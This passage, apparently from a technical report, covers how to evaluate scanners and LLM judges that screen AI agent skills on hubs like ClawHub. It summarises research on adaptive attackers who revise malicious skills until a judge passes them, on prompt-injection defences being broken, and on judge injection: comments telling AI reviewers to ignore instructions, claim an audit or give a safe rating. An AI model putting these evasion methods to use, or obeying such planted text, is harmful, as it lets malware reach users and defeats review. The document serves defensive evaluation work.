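Koc and colleagues describe skillspector's findings as advice about risk, not accusations or grounds for blocking. A skill that can delete files may deserve a warning even if its author is honest. In their snapshot, skillspector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub's final judge called suspicious but only 14 of the 206 it called malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206. (The final judge sees the scanners' findings, so this comparison is partly circular.)

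The scanners also disagree about which skills to flag. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three of VirusTotal, skillspector and ClawHub's rule engine, and 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by just one of them. Xiong and Zhang found that three scanners disagreed on 38% of the 61,990 skills they had all covered.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that in March 2026 scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. When they compared flagged skills with the GitHub projects around them, only 15 of 2,887 flagged skill-project pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This suggests that most of the flags were false alarms, but 0.52% is a share of flagged items, so it doesn't measure how common malicious skills are on a hub. An attacker can also build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

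### A marketplace scan with flags checked by hand

A much stricter threshold can make precision usable even at low prevalence. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a scan of 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh with a system called Locate-and-Judge. The system splits each skill's text into passages and runs a small language model over the whole skill to find the passages that get the most attention (the weight the model gives each piece of text). A larger model then scores the top five passages, and the system flags the skill if any score exceeds a threshold. The scan cost about $34.

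The team chose a threshold that had produced no false positives on a calibration set. On a separate laboratory test set, it again produced no false positives among 120 benign skills but caught only 11 of 21 malicious ones.

Two of the researchers then reviewed 359 flagged skills from the hubs. Some were flagged in a second scan, in which the same larger model read each skill in full.

| Reviewers' decision | Skills |
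|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive security tools that do not attack their user | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Still disputed | 121 |

The reported precision of 83% (131 of 158) excludes the security tools and the disputed skills. If the security tools count as wrong flags, precision falls to 55%. Adding the disputed skills makes it 36% if they are all benign and 70% if they are all malicious. A hub has to handle all 359 flags, so the range from 36% to 70% is a better guide to its workload than 83%.

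Even 36% is a good result at such a low prevalence. If the 359 were all the flags, as the paper's totals imply, the two scans together flagged just 0.27% of the skills, so their combined false positive rate cannot have been much higher than that. (The paper also calls the 359 a sample, and the rate would be higher if there were more.)

The run also gives a second estimate of prevalence. Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 malicious skills. If its recall on the hubs matched the 52% it had in the laboratory, there were about 208 malicious skills, a prevalence of 0.15%. The laboratory test was small, and the 95% confidence interval for its recall gives a prevalence between 0.11% and 0.25%.

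The overlap between the scans offers a check. Locate-and-Judge caught 59 of the 81 malicious skills that the full-text scan found, which suggests a recall of 73% and a total of about 150 malicious skills. That total is probably too low, because both scans used the same judge and so would tend to miss the same skills. Both estimates also omit attacks hidden only in scripts, which the system was not designed to find.

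### What a perfect score on 100 skills allows

*SkillVetBench* reports that the judge that caught all 78 of its malicious skills also flagged none of the 22 benign ones. The Wilson interval shows which true rates are compatible with a result like this. For an observed proportion p in n items, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When the judge gets all n items right, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). For recall, this is 78/81.84, or about 95%. For the benign skills it is 22/25.84, or about 85%, so the false positive rate could be as high as 15%.

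At 1% prevalence, a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 15% give a precision of 6%, while perfect rates give 100%. The test results are consistent with almost any precision between 6% and 100%, nearly all because the test included only 22 benign skills. To show that precision at 1% prevalence is at least 50%, the judge would need to pass about 400 benign skills without a false alarm, and to show that it is at least 90%, about 3,600.

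The perfect score is uncertain because the paper's comparison table gives the judge a precision of 0.96, which would mean three false positives instead of none. Three out of 22 is a false positive rate of 14%, and precision at 1% prevalence would then be about 7%.

*SkillVetBench*'s public leaderboard counts a skill as vulnerable if its risk rating is medium or higher, which covers 39.2% of 1,299 evaluations. Counting only high and critical ratings would lower the share to 4.4%. The leaderboard measures risk, not malice, but a hub that used these ratings to decide which skills to block would face the same choice of threshold.

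### Blocking, warning and queueing for review

The right threshold depends on what the hub does with a flag. If a correct flag saves B and a wrong one costs C, acting on flags is worthwhile on average when precision is above C/(B + C). In terms of the judge's own rates, this means

R/F > (C/B) × (1 − π)/π.

The judge is R/F times as likely to flag a malicious skill as a benign one. The dollar amounts in the table are invented.

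| Use of the flag | Saved by a correct flag | Cost of a wrong flag | Precision needed | R/F needed at 1% prevalence | R/F needed at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the skill | $1,000 | $500 | 33% | 50 | 312 |
| Warn the user | $300 | $10 | 3.2% | 3.3 | 21 |
| Queue for human review | $985 | $15 | 1.5% | 1.5 | 9.5 |

A wrongful block costs the most because an honest author has to appeal and users lose a working skill. A warning prevents harm only if the user heeds it, and the table is based on the assumption that users do so 30% of the time. A review costs $15 of someone's time whether or not the flag is right.

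The judge with 93.0% recall and a 6.3% false positive rate has an R/F of about 15. At 1% prevalence, it is good enough for warnings and a review queue, but not for blocking. At 0.16%, it is good enough only for the review queue.

These are averages over all flagged skills. A judge can meet the required average even if flagging the least suspicious of those skills does more harm than good, so a hub should lower the threshold only until flagging the least suspicious ones does as much good as harm.

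Warnings become less useful as they become more common. If ClawHub displayed every skillspector recommendation as a warning, users would see one on nearly half of all skills, and many would stop reading them. If only 5% of users heed a warning, the precision needed rises from 3.2% to 17%.

False alarms are most acceptable when flags go to a review queue, but staff time limits how many can be handled. A hub that receives 1,000 skills a day at 1% prevalence would get about 72 flags from this judge, which would take 18 hours to review at 15 minutes each. A detector that flags 45.8% of skills would create about 115 hours of review a day. Etteib and colleagues chose their strictest threshold because they planned to review every flag by hand, and accepted low recall in return.

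A hub can set two thresholds on the same judge's scores, blocking the highest-scoring components and sending the middle range to reviewers. Verdict labels can serve the same purpose. In the snapshot from Koc and colleagues, ClawHub's final judge labeled 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. Blocking only the skills labeled malicious would affect 0.31% of the hub, while blocking both groups would affect 38%.

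Moving the threshold can't make a signal useful if it is common in both malicious and benign skills. Yang and colleagues found that the undeclared network access rule in the scanner skillscan-security fired on 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones, an R/F of only 1.6. If the scanner blocked every skill that triggered this rule, 1.6% of the blocked skills would be malicious at 1% prevalence.

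### Fixing the threshold before the test

Suppose an evaluator tests a judge on 22 benign skills and sets the threshold just above their highest score. The test will show no false positives, however poor the judge is. A new benign skill from the same source has a 1 in 23 chance of scoring higher than all 22, so the expected false positive rate is 4.3%. If 1% of skills are malicious, that gives a precision of about 19% even with perfect recall, although precision appeared to be 100% in the test.

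Etteib and colleagues avoided this by setting their threshold on 151 skills and freezing it before using the 141 test skills. *SkillVetBench* acknowledges that it did not tune its thresholds on a separate set. If a detector outputs only a score, as AI-Infra-Guard does, the evaluator also has to decide which scores count as a flag before seeing the test skills' scores.

An evaluator should first decide what the hub will do with flagged components, then work out what false positive rate the hub can tolerate, and then set the threshold on a calibration set. The evaluator then reports the single test set result at that threshold, even if another threshold would have looked better. Any new threshold, including one a hub chooses after deployment, needs fresh test data.

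A strict false positive target requires a large calibration set. At a target rate of 0.1%, only about ten of 10,000 benign skills should score above the threshold. A hub can draw the 10,000 at random from its recent uploads, since nearly all will be benign. Before setting the threshold, its reviewers need to read only the few dozen with the highest scores and remove any malicious ones.

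## Testing against an attacker who adapts to the judge

A test on fixed samples shows the judge one version of each attack. When a hub rejects a malicious skill, its author can change it and upload it again, and only one version has to pass. If the judge's recall is R and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is

P(k) = 1 − R^k.

If a judge has a recall of 95% and its misses are independent, an attacker's chance of getting at least one version past it is 5% with one version, 51% with 14 and 90% with 45. To keep that chance below 5% for an attacker with 50 versions, the judge would need a recall of about 99.9%.

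### Why real tries are not independent

Versions of one skill resemble each other, so a judge that catches the first will probably catch the second. In the extreme case, a judge always catches 95% of attacks and never catches the other 5%. Its recall is 95%, but someone who keeps uploading small variations of an attack it catches will never succeed. More generally, if attack i passes with probability pᵢ on every try, the average chance of success within k tries is

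1 − (1/n) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)^k, summed over the n attacks.

This is never higher than 1 − R^k, and for more than one try it is lower whenever some attacks are easier than others.

An attacker who learns from a judge's verdicts can become more likely to pass with each try. The attacker can switch to different kinds of attack until one passes, then keep using it. Each rejection can also help the attacker work out what to change, especially if it comes with an explanation. With a judge like skillspector, whose verdicts can differ between identical runs, the attacker may be able to pass by resubmitting the same attack.

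The overall effect of repeated attempts has to be measured. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which an adaptive attacker tried to hijack through text planted in coding environments. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The estimate for ten was close, but the estimate for a hundred was far too high, probably because some cases were much harder than others. The single-attempt rate was still a worse guide to how often a patient attacker would succeed.

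### What an adaptive test has to specify

"We tested against an adaptive attacker" means little without details. The table gives two example settings for a hub's judge.

| What to specify | A casual attacker | A determined attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The hub's public documentation | The judge's prompt, rules and backend model |
| Feedback | Accepted or rejected | Every finding, with its severity and explanation |
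| Number of tries | 5 uploads | 500 private runs |
| Attacking model | A cheap model, or none | The strongest model the evaluator can get |
| Check for harm | An agent runs every version that passes | The same |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes attackers who can see a model's internals, those who see its outputs with confidence scores, and those who see only the outputs. Whether the attacker has the judge's prompt and rules also matters. ClawHub has published its production configuration, so a test of its judge should include an attacker who has read it. A hub that keeps its judge secret can test it against attackers with and without the prompt and rules. The difference in results shows how much protection the secrecy provides.

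The evaluator should count every call the attacker makes to the judge as a try, including calls to a private copy. A limit on uploads restrains only attackers who can't run their own copy of the judge.

**The attacking model.** An attack can fail because the judge is good or because the attack is bad. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a defence for agents, tried an existing tool that learns attacks by trial and error. For most combinations of model and defence, the tool never had a success to learn from, and *RAISED* rightly does not count this as robustness. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that the only open-source adaptive attacker they could reproduce rarely succeeded, even against older models. Their own attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes, did much better.

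A cautious attacking model can also make a judge look better than it is. In *SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote malicious skills and revised them to avoid detection, but in the final round it refused or failed to revise 42.9% of them. A real attacker could switch to a model that doesn't refuse. It helps to run the same attacker against a judge known to be weak, because if it fails there, it is too weak to test a strong judge.

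As an attacker makes a malicious skill subtler, the attack may stop working. A judge that passes the now harmless skill is right, but an evaluator who doesn't check whether the skill still causes harm would record a miss. Guo and colleagues discarded about 14% of the malicious skills they generated for MalSkillBench because the attacks failed in the sandbox.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on realistic changes to a malicious program. The last column of the table shows how they apply to skills.

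| Constraint | In their Android test | In a test of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | The attacker could only add code, taken from benign apps | The evaluator states which files the attacker may edit |
| Preserved behaviour | The additions left the malicious code untouched | An agent runs the altered skill and it does the same harm |
| Plausibility | The additions were real code, and the app still started | The skill still does its advertised job and looks normal to a reader |
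| Robustness to preprocessing | The additions survived the removal of redundant code | The changes survive whatever the judge's software strips out |

### Recall as a function of tries

The result of an adaptive test is a curve. The evaluator starts with n malicious skills and gives the attacker up to k tries to get each one past the judge. Recall after k tries, R(k), is the share of the n skills for which no harmful version has passed. With invented counts for 50 skills, it might look like this:

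| Tries allowed per skill | Skills with no harmful version passed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 92% |
| 5 | 40 | 80% |
| 20 | 31 | 62% |
| 100 | 27 | 54% |

The sample size is 50 no matter how many versions the attacker submits, so the 95% confidence interval for the last row is about 40% to 67%. The interval is wider if several of the 50 come from the same campaign. The evaluator should also report the judge's false positive rate at the same threshold, because a judge that flags everything would have perfect recall after any number of tries.

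Some studies alter only samples that the detector caught in the first place. If A(k) is the share of those that get through within k tries, and R₀ is recall on the unaltered samples, then

R(k) = R₀ × [1 − A(k)].

Suppose a judge catches 90% of unaltered malicious skills, and an attacker then gets 40% of those past it within 20 tries. The judge's recall is then 54%, although its failure rate in the adaptive part of the test is only 40%.

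An attacker can beat a defence even when very few individual attempts succeed, so a low success rate per attempt can be falsely reassuring. Nasr and colleagues held a contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents. One challenge used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode with MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice to detect planted instructions. Contestants beat it, although only 0.4% of their submissions succeeded.

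### Android malware that still works after alteration

Malware researchers have run tests like these for years. Pierazzi and colleagues used apps from 2017 and 2018 to train the malware classifier DREBIN and a version of it hardened against evasion. They split about 170,000 apps into training and test sets at random rather than by date, so that they would not mistake drift for evasion. Their attacker knew everything about the classifiers, including the training data and learned weights.

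They then altered the malware in the test set that each classifier had caught, 5,330 apps for DREBIN and 4,108 for the hardened version. Every app they managed to alter got past the classifier, not counting apps on which their code-analysis software crashed. Most alterations took less than 100 seconds. The team installed and started the altered apps on an emulator to check that they still ran. They didn't test whether the apps still did harm, but assumed so because they had left the malicious code unchanged.

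A 100% success rate for an attacker who knows everything is hard to apply to real use. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who knew much less. The attacker practised on a substitute classifier trained on different apps, then could query the real classifier up to 20 times per app, receiving only "benign" or "malicious" each time. They ran 379,680 attack evaluations across seven classifiers and three ways of describing an app.

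| How the attacker chose its changes | Success within 20 queries |
|---|---|
| Learned by trial and error (REPLICANT) | 78.8% |
| Best earlier method | 65.2% |
| At random | 59.4% |
| Worst earlier method | 56.6% |

All the test apps were malware that every classifier had caught, so recall on them started at 100%. It fell to about 21% within 20 queries. When the substitute had the same design as the target, the attack's success rate rose to 96.6%, with an average of 3.6 queries.

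The random attacker is the most informative row for anyone who doubts that real attackers are skilled. It picked its changes blindly, and still got past the classifiers more often than not. Most of the damage came from having a stock of workable changes and permission to retry. (Assembling that stock took researchers some skill, but using it takes none.)

McFadden and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker perfects an app against the substitute and then submits it unchanged to the real classifier. This worked for 43.3% of the apps. For a hub, the equivalent would be an attacker who practises on some other judge and uploads once, leaving no rejected versions in the logs.

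The classifiers became easier to evade as they aged. The attacker succeeded with 70.0% of malware from the classifiers' training year, about 79% from the year after, 89.4% from two years after and 95.4% from three years after. The classifiers still caught all of these apps in unaltered form, so ordinary recall would not have revealed the change. This suggests that a new judge's score in an adaptive test would be too optimistic a year later.

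### Training against drift and evasion

Developers can retrain a malware classifier on new samples to counter drift, or on evasive samples to make it harder to evade. McFadden and colleagues tested both over three years. The table gives the area under time (roughly a monthly average) for F1 and for the attackers' success.

| How the classifier was trained | F1 over time | Success of an attacker who sees scores | Success of an attacker who sees only verdicts |
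|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on ordinary apps | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Updated monthly with new apps | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Once, with evasive samples added | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Evasive samples at the start, then monthly updates with new apps | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates with both | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Updating the classifier for drift nearly doubled its F1 but left it almost as easy to evade as before. Training on evasive samples stopped the attackers but barely helped with drift. In the fourth row, the classifier started out hardened, but routine updates with ordinary apps removed some of that protection. A maintainer could easily miss this loss because it didn't show up in F1.

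The near-zero rates are much too optimistic because the attackers in this experiment learned their methods in the original training period and never adjusted to the updated classifiers. In a separate experiment, fresh attackers trained directly against the hardened classifiers succeeded 9.9% or 16.3% of the time, depending on the method. In another, the classifiers were trained against half of the changes available to attackers, and their resistance was mostly limited to that half. An attacker restricted to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time.

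A judge's maintainers usually edit a prompt instead of retraining a classifier, so the Android results may not carry over. But a team that adds this month's campaigns to the prompt and then checks recall on those campaigns makes the same mistake, because it has tested only for drift.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues found a similar reversal when they tested 12 published defences for language models against jailbreaks (a user's attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. When the team attacked each defence with whichever methods seemed most promising, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them.

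Four of the defences are detectors that screen text before an agent acts on it, so they are the most similar to a hub's judge. The main automated attack on them used a language model to revise the planted text based on how earlier versions had done. It had up to 800 queries per case and could see the detector's confidence score. In the table, "fixed attack" means a standard template from the AgentDojo benchmark.

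| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro agent | Adaptive attack, same agent | Median queries to first success | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini agent | Adaptive attack, same agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |

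With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a detector. A team that used only this attack would have concluded that all five set-ups were perfectly safe. The adaptive attack shows that they were not, and also that they differ, since PIGuard and Model Armor stopped some attacks and PromptGuard stopped none on balance. (The medians leave out cases in which the attack never succeeded, so they understate the effort.)

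PIGuard resisted attacks relatively well, but with it the Gemini agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without a detector. Some of PIGuard's resistance probably came from blocking too much.

People did better than the automated attack. More than 500 took part in the contest, which offered prizes worth $20,000. On the 29 cases that both attempted, the contestants as a group succeeded every time and the automated attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the group, because a case counted as a success if any contestant succeeded. Three contestants tried all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

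Later work mostly supports the warning, though the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two on several of the same defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success of the best attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose by 11.5 points. These increases are much smaller than those in the table above, so you can't estimate a defence's score against adaptive attacks by applying a standard discount to its score against fixed ones.

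Narisetty and colleagues found that one defence, Progent, stayed effective against an adaptive attack. Progent checks each of the agent's actions against fixed rules about what the agent may do, rather than trying to recognize malicious text. It reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. The team calls this one small data point, from a weak model and a single hand-made attack. If the result holds up, it would support limiting what a skill can do after installation, but it would not help a judge, which has to recognize malice from text that the attacker wrote.

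Kurakin and colleagues designed their November 2026 test after older attacks had largely stopped working on newer models. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models were failing less than 1% of the time on attacks saved from a public contest. The new attacker still succeeded against every model often enough that the team concluded the problem remains unsolved, and every model's resistance fell as the attacking model improved. The attacker only had to make an agent take an unrelated and usually harmless action. Models might refuse harmful actions, so real attacks could succeed less often than the attacks in this test.

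### Attacks written for skill judges

*SkillMutator* applies this kind of test to skills. Kim and colleagues took 17 official skills from Anthropic and had a language model add an attack to each in several ways. Three scanners then examined the result. If any of them detected the attack, the model received the findings and tried again, for up to five versions in all. The table shows how often three OpenAI models, acting as judges, detected the attacks in the final versions.

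| Model that wrote the attacks | Number of skills | Detected by GPT-4o-mini | Detected by GPT-5.4-mini | Detected by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 35.4% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63 | 9.5% | 71.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 23.7% | 79.0% | 86.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that detection depends on the relative capability of the attacking and judging models. The table clearly shows that the judge's capability matters, since the stronger judge did better on every set of attacks, usually by a wide margin. There is only weak evidence that a stronger attacker does better. Moving from the weakest attacker to the strongest lowered GPT-5.4's detection rate by less than three points, which could easily be due to chance in samples of this size, and the other two judges did worst against the middle attacker. The agent experiments by Kurakin and colleagues are better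 evidence that the attacker's capability matters.

Feedback helped the attackers a little. When GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the language-model scanner detected 92.1% of first versions and 85.5% of second versions, a drop of five skills. Detection then recovered slightly. A real attacker would keep the best version instead of the latest, so the figures for final versions may overstate the judges' performance.

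The 86.8% also measures how often the judge's report mentioned the planted attack, according to another language model that knew what the attack was, rather than how often the judge would have blocked the skill. GPT-5.4 reported problems in all 17 of the original skills too, averaging 9.6 per skill, so a hub that blocked every skill with a reported problem would have blocked the originals as well. Yang and colleagues found that judges often identify malicious content and then dismiss it or rate it too low, and this measure would count those cases as detections.

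Kim and colleagues also do not report having an agent run the altered skills to see whether they still did harm, so some of the skills that the judges missed may have been harmless. Others involve hidden advertising or deliberately inefficient code, which many hubs would not call malicious.

Rule-based and commercial scanners detected at most 17% of the attacks, but adaptation explains only part of this. One commercial scanner, SkillScan, was not part of the feedback loop and still detected at most 1.3%. These scanners mostly look for suspicious code, but many of the attacks depend on how the written instructions and the scripts work together.

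The study's own judge, a small model fine-tuned for the task, detected 88.2% of GPT-5.4's attack skills, one more skill than GPT-5.4 itself detected. However, the attacker had refined those skills against other scanners, so the 88.2% is a score on fixed samples. To test the new judge against an adaptive attacker, the team would have to let the attacker refine its skills against that judge.

In June 2026, Trail of Bits tested existing scanners with its own malicious skills. The *Pretext* paper from September 2026 also concerns skills that get past scanners.

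### Are real attackers this capable?

A reasonable objection to all of these experiments is that their attackers are stronger than most of those seen so far. Most malicious skills found to date are crude, and most of Guo and colleagues' samples from the wild came from two accounts. Research attackers get confidence scores, hundreds of queries and large computing budgets. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break, and they accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. A hub with limited money might reasonably prefer a judge that stops nearly all crude attacks to one that does slightly better against experts.

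Limited access is weak protection for a hub's judge. An attacker who wants to beat ClawHub's judge can download its configuration and run it themselves, with full findings and unlimited tries. This is better feedback than McFadden and colleagues gave their attacker. The automated attack by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Kim and colleagues paid about $0.028 to scan a skill with GPT-5.4, so 200 tries would cost around $5.50, plus the cost of the attacking model. Attackers can sometimes query commercial scanners too, since Kim and colleagues ran one from Snyk repeatedly in their feedback loop.

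The claim that real attackers are crude is harder to assess. VirusTotal flags most of the wild skills in MalSkillBench, and an attacker could have checked for that before uploading. But antivirus engines keep adding malware as analysts report it, so VirusTotal may not have flagged these skills when they were uploaded. A skill that fooled every scanner and reviewer would still be listed as benign and missing from collections of wild samples, so the known samples would look crude whether or not some attackers adapt that well.

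A better test is whether campaigns changed once hubs began scanning, but the figures for ClawHub are only suggestive. Koi counted about 7.7% of the hub as malicious in mid-February 2026. At the end of May, when several scanners were checking its skills, ClawHub's final judge labeled 0.31% malicious. The two counts use different definitions. Scanning may have driven crude attackers away or removed their skills quickly, but it may also have missed attacks that nobody recognizes.

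The kind of skill that remained is slightly more informative. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the judge labeled malicious in May, or 73%, compared with 87.9% of the wild skills in MalSkillBench. Attackers moving away from what VirusTotal catches could explain such a drop, but it could also happen without any attacker changing anything, because a hub that removes the skills VirusTotal flags is left with a larger share of those it misses. Neither figure compares the same attacker before and after a rejection.

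Hubs that keep rejected uploads could use their own records to find out whether attackers are responding to the judge. They would group uploads by campaign and run a frozen copy of the judge on each campaign's first and last versions. If the last versions pass more often, but only in campaigns that had a skill rejected, attackers are responding to the judge. The method would miss attackers who test privately, so a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

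Until a hub does this, it makes sense to report recall for both kinds of attacker. Recall on unaltered wild campaigns measures how well the judge catches the crude attacks that hubs are known to receive. Recall after 5 or 20 tries with only verdicts as feedback measures how well it catches a patient attacker with little skill. The random strategy in *REPLICANT* suggests that hubs should worry about this kind of attacker. The test with full knowledge and hundreds of tries is the most expensive of the three, and it matters most for a judge whose prompt is public, because anyone can then run the same test in private.

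## Testing whether a component can instruct its judge

Most of the attackers described so far changed a malicious component until the detector no longer recognized it. Against an LLM judge, an attacker can instead leave the malicious part unchanged and add text that tells the judge what to conclude.

### Instructions and evidence in one channel

The classifier DREBIN scores an Android app by adding up weights learned in training. A sentence claiming that the app is harmless doesn't affect the score unless training gave that string a weight, and no sentence can change how DREBIN adds up the weights. Attackers can still evade DREBIN, but only by changing the app features it measures.

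An LLM judge receives the hub's instructions and the component as one sequence of text. It must distinguish the hub's instructions from the component it is judging, even though it was trained to follow instructions. Skills make this harder because even benign ones consist of instructions.

The added text can influence the judge without being a command. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes instruction attacks, which order the judge to give a certain verdict, from content attacks, which change the material and context that the judge weighs. A false statement that a security team has audited a skill is a content attack, because it leaves the judge's task unchanged but gives it a bad reason to return a favorable verdict.

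### Attacks on the judge and attacks on the agent

The last written step of the CSV summarizer tells the agent to upload the user's file. That step is an attack on the agent, which reads it after installation. If the author adds a note telling reviewers that the upload is officially approved, the note is judge injection. Both can appear in the same file, but they have different readers and need different tests.

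| | Attack on the agent | Judge injection |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The user's agent | The hub's judge |
| When it works | After installation | During review |
| What the attacker wants | A harmful action | A passing verdict, or no verdict |
| How to measure success | The agent does harm in a sandbox | The verdict changes when the text is added |

A judge can be good at detecting attacks on agents and still be easy to mislead. In *SkillVetBench*, the judge flagged all 19 prompt-injection skills, while ClawScan flagged only three. That score measures detection, and it could be just as high for a judge that would reverse its verdict after reading one well-placed sentence. *Skill-Inject* (2026) mainly tests whether agents obey instructions planted in skill files, with LLM judges as a possible screen, so its attack success rates describe agents, not judges.

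### Malware and skills that address AI reviewers

Malware authors have been putting messages to AI reviewers in their code since at least 2025. *AI in malware* (Smadja and Herzog) describes a prototype uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025 as the first attempt seen in real malware to command an AI analyst. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) gives an earlier example, a script with a comment telling AI tools they didn't need to analyze it. Over the next 15 months, at least four other actors copied that comment word for word into nine more scripts.

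Fetterman's collection for the security group Cisco Talos has 84 samples from four malware families, gathered between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The typical technique must have done worse, but copying a comment takes an attacker almost no effort.

Some components contain text meant to stop the review altogether. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a code comment containing a request AI models refuse on safety grounds. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Russian hackers planted the comment in a malicious script. A scanner that refuses to continue may never reach a verdict, and the attacker benefits if the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as a pass.

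The best recent evidence on skills is VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, 6,637 of them malicious. Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code, only written instructions. In 90 of the 6,637 (1.4%), the skill's author had hidden instructions where a person viewing the file would probably not see them.

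Most of these 90 are not known cases of judge injection. The hiding works only on people, because an agent reads the whole file, as does any judge that receives it raw. One published sample does contain a passage addressed to automated reviewers, with a claim that the skill has passed an audit and a request for a safe rating. VirusTotal does not report how many samples contain such passages, so their frequency is unknown.

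### Controlled tests and why they disagree

Researchers first studied the problem in LLM judges that grade writing. Raina, Liusie and Gales found in 2024 that adding a short phrase to a text could raise its score. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a later attack, JudgeDeceiver, which automatically searches for text that produces the verdict the attacker wants. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* tested five judges in 2026, and its adaptive attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time.

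Tests on code give less consistent results. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) began with real scripts on the company's platform that contained thousands of lines of notices to AI. Cloudflare then added similar notices to 100 scripts it knew were malicious or abusive and ran seven models on them. With 20 notices, one model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%.

Across all seven models, average detection was 67.3% without notices, 53.3% when notices made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that notices deceive the models when sparse but expose the attacker when dense.

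File size may explain much of this. Twenty notices make up less than 1% of a file only when the file is large. With or without notices, the models caught nearly all scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB. The drop from 90% to 67% is better evidence because it comes from one model on one set of scripts, although there was no test with neutral text to measure the effect of added length alone.

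*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) used matched versions of 100 code samples. Thornton wrote each sample with one security flaw and varied only the comments, which were absent, accurate, neutral or deceptive. Deceptive comments changed eight models' detection rates by between −5% and +4%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. More elaborate deceptions, tried on 30 of the samples, did no better.

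This is good evidence that fixed comments do not have a large effect on code review, but it can't rule out a small one. If a model lost eight detections and gained three across 100 cases, its detection rate would fall by five points, but the usual significance test would give p = 0.23. A test of this size would therefore often miss a real drop of five points.

Thornton also left out attackers who revise their comments against a known model. *ALIBI* (2026) reports that comments adapted this way misled several types of LLM vulnerability detectors.

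Thornton suggests that code reviewers resist deception because they can check the answer in the code, whereas grading scientific papers relies more on opinion. Judging skills falls somewhere in between. A script that gives a stranger remote command-line access is malicious regardless of its comments. But whether sending a file to a company's server is theft depends on what the user agreed to, and the judge's evidence for that comes partly from a description the attacker wrote. Judge injection should therefore work best on attacks that consist only of instructions, and evaluators should report results for those attacks separately.

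### A paired test

To measure judge injection, an evaluator needs three versions of each malicious component:

1. the plain component;
2. the same component with text addressed to the judge;
3. the same component with neutral text of equal length in the same place, such as notes on past versions.

The test includes the neutral version because extra text can change a verdict regardless of its content. The added text makes the file longer, pushes the malicious part further from the start and may take the file over a size limit. A judge may also return a different verdict when it is run again on the same file.

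In a hypothetical case, a judge reads 200 malicious skills in their plain form and flags 190. The evaluator then checks what happens to those 190.

| Version | Still flagged | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With text addressed to the judge | 171 | 19 | 10.0% |
| With neutral text | 186 | 4 | 2.1% |

The best estimate of judge injection's effect is the difference, 15 skills or 7.9 percentage points. An evaluator without the neutral version would have reported 10%.

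McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the skills that got different verdicts in the two altered versions. If b skills were lost only with the addressed text and c only with the neutral text, and c is the smaller number, then

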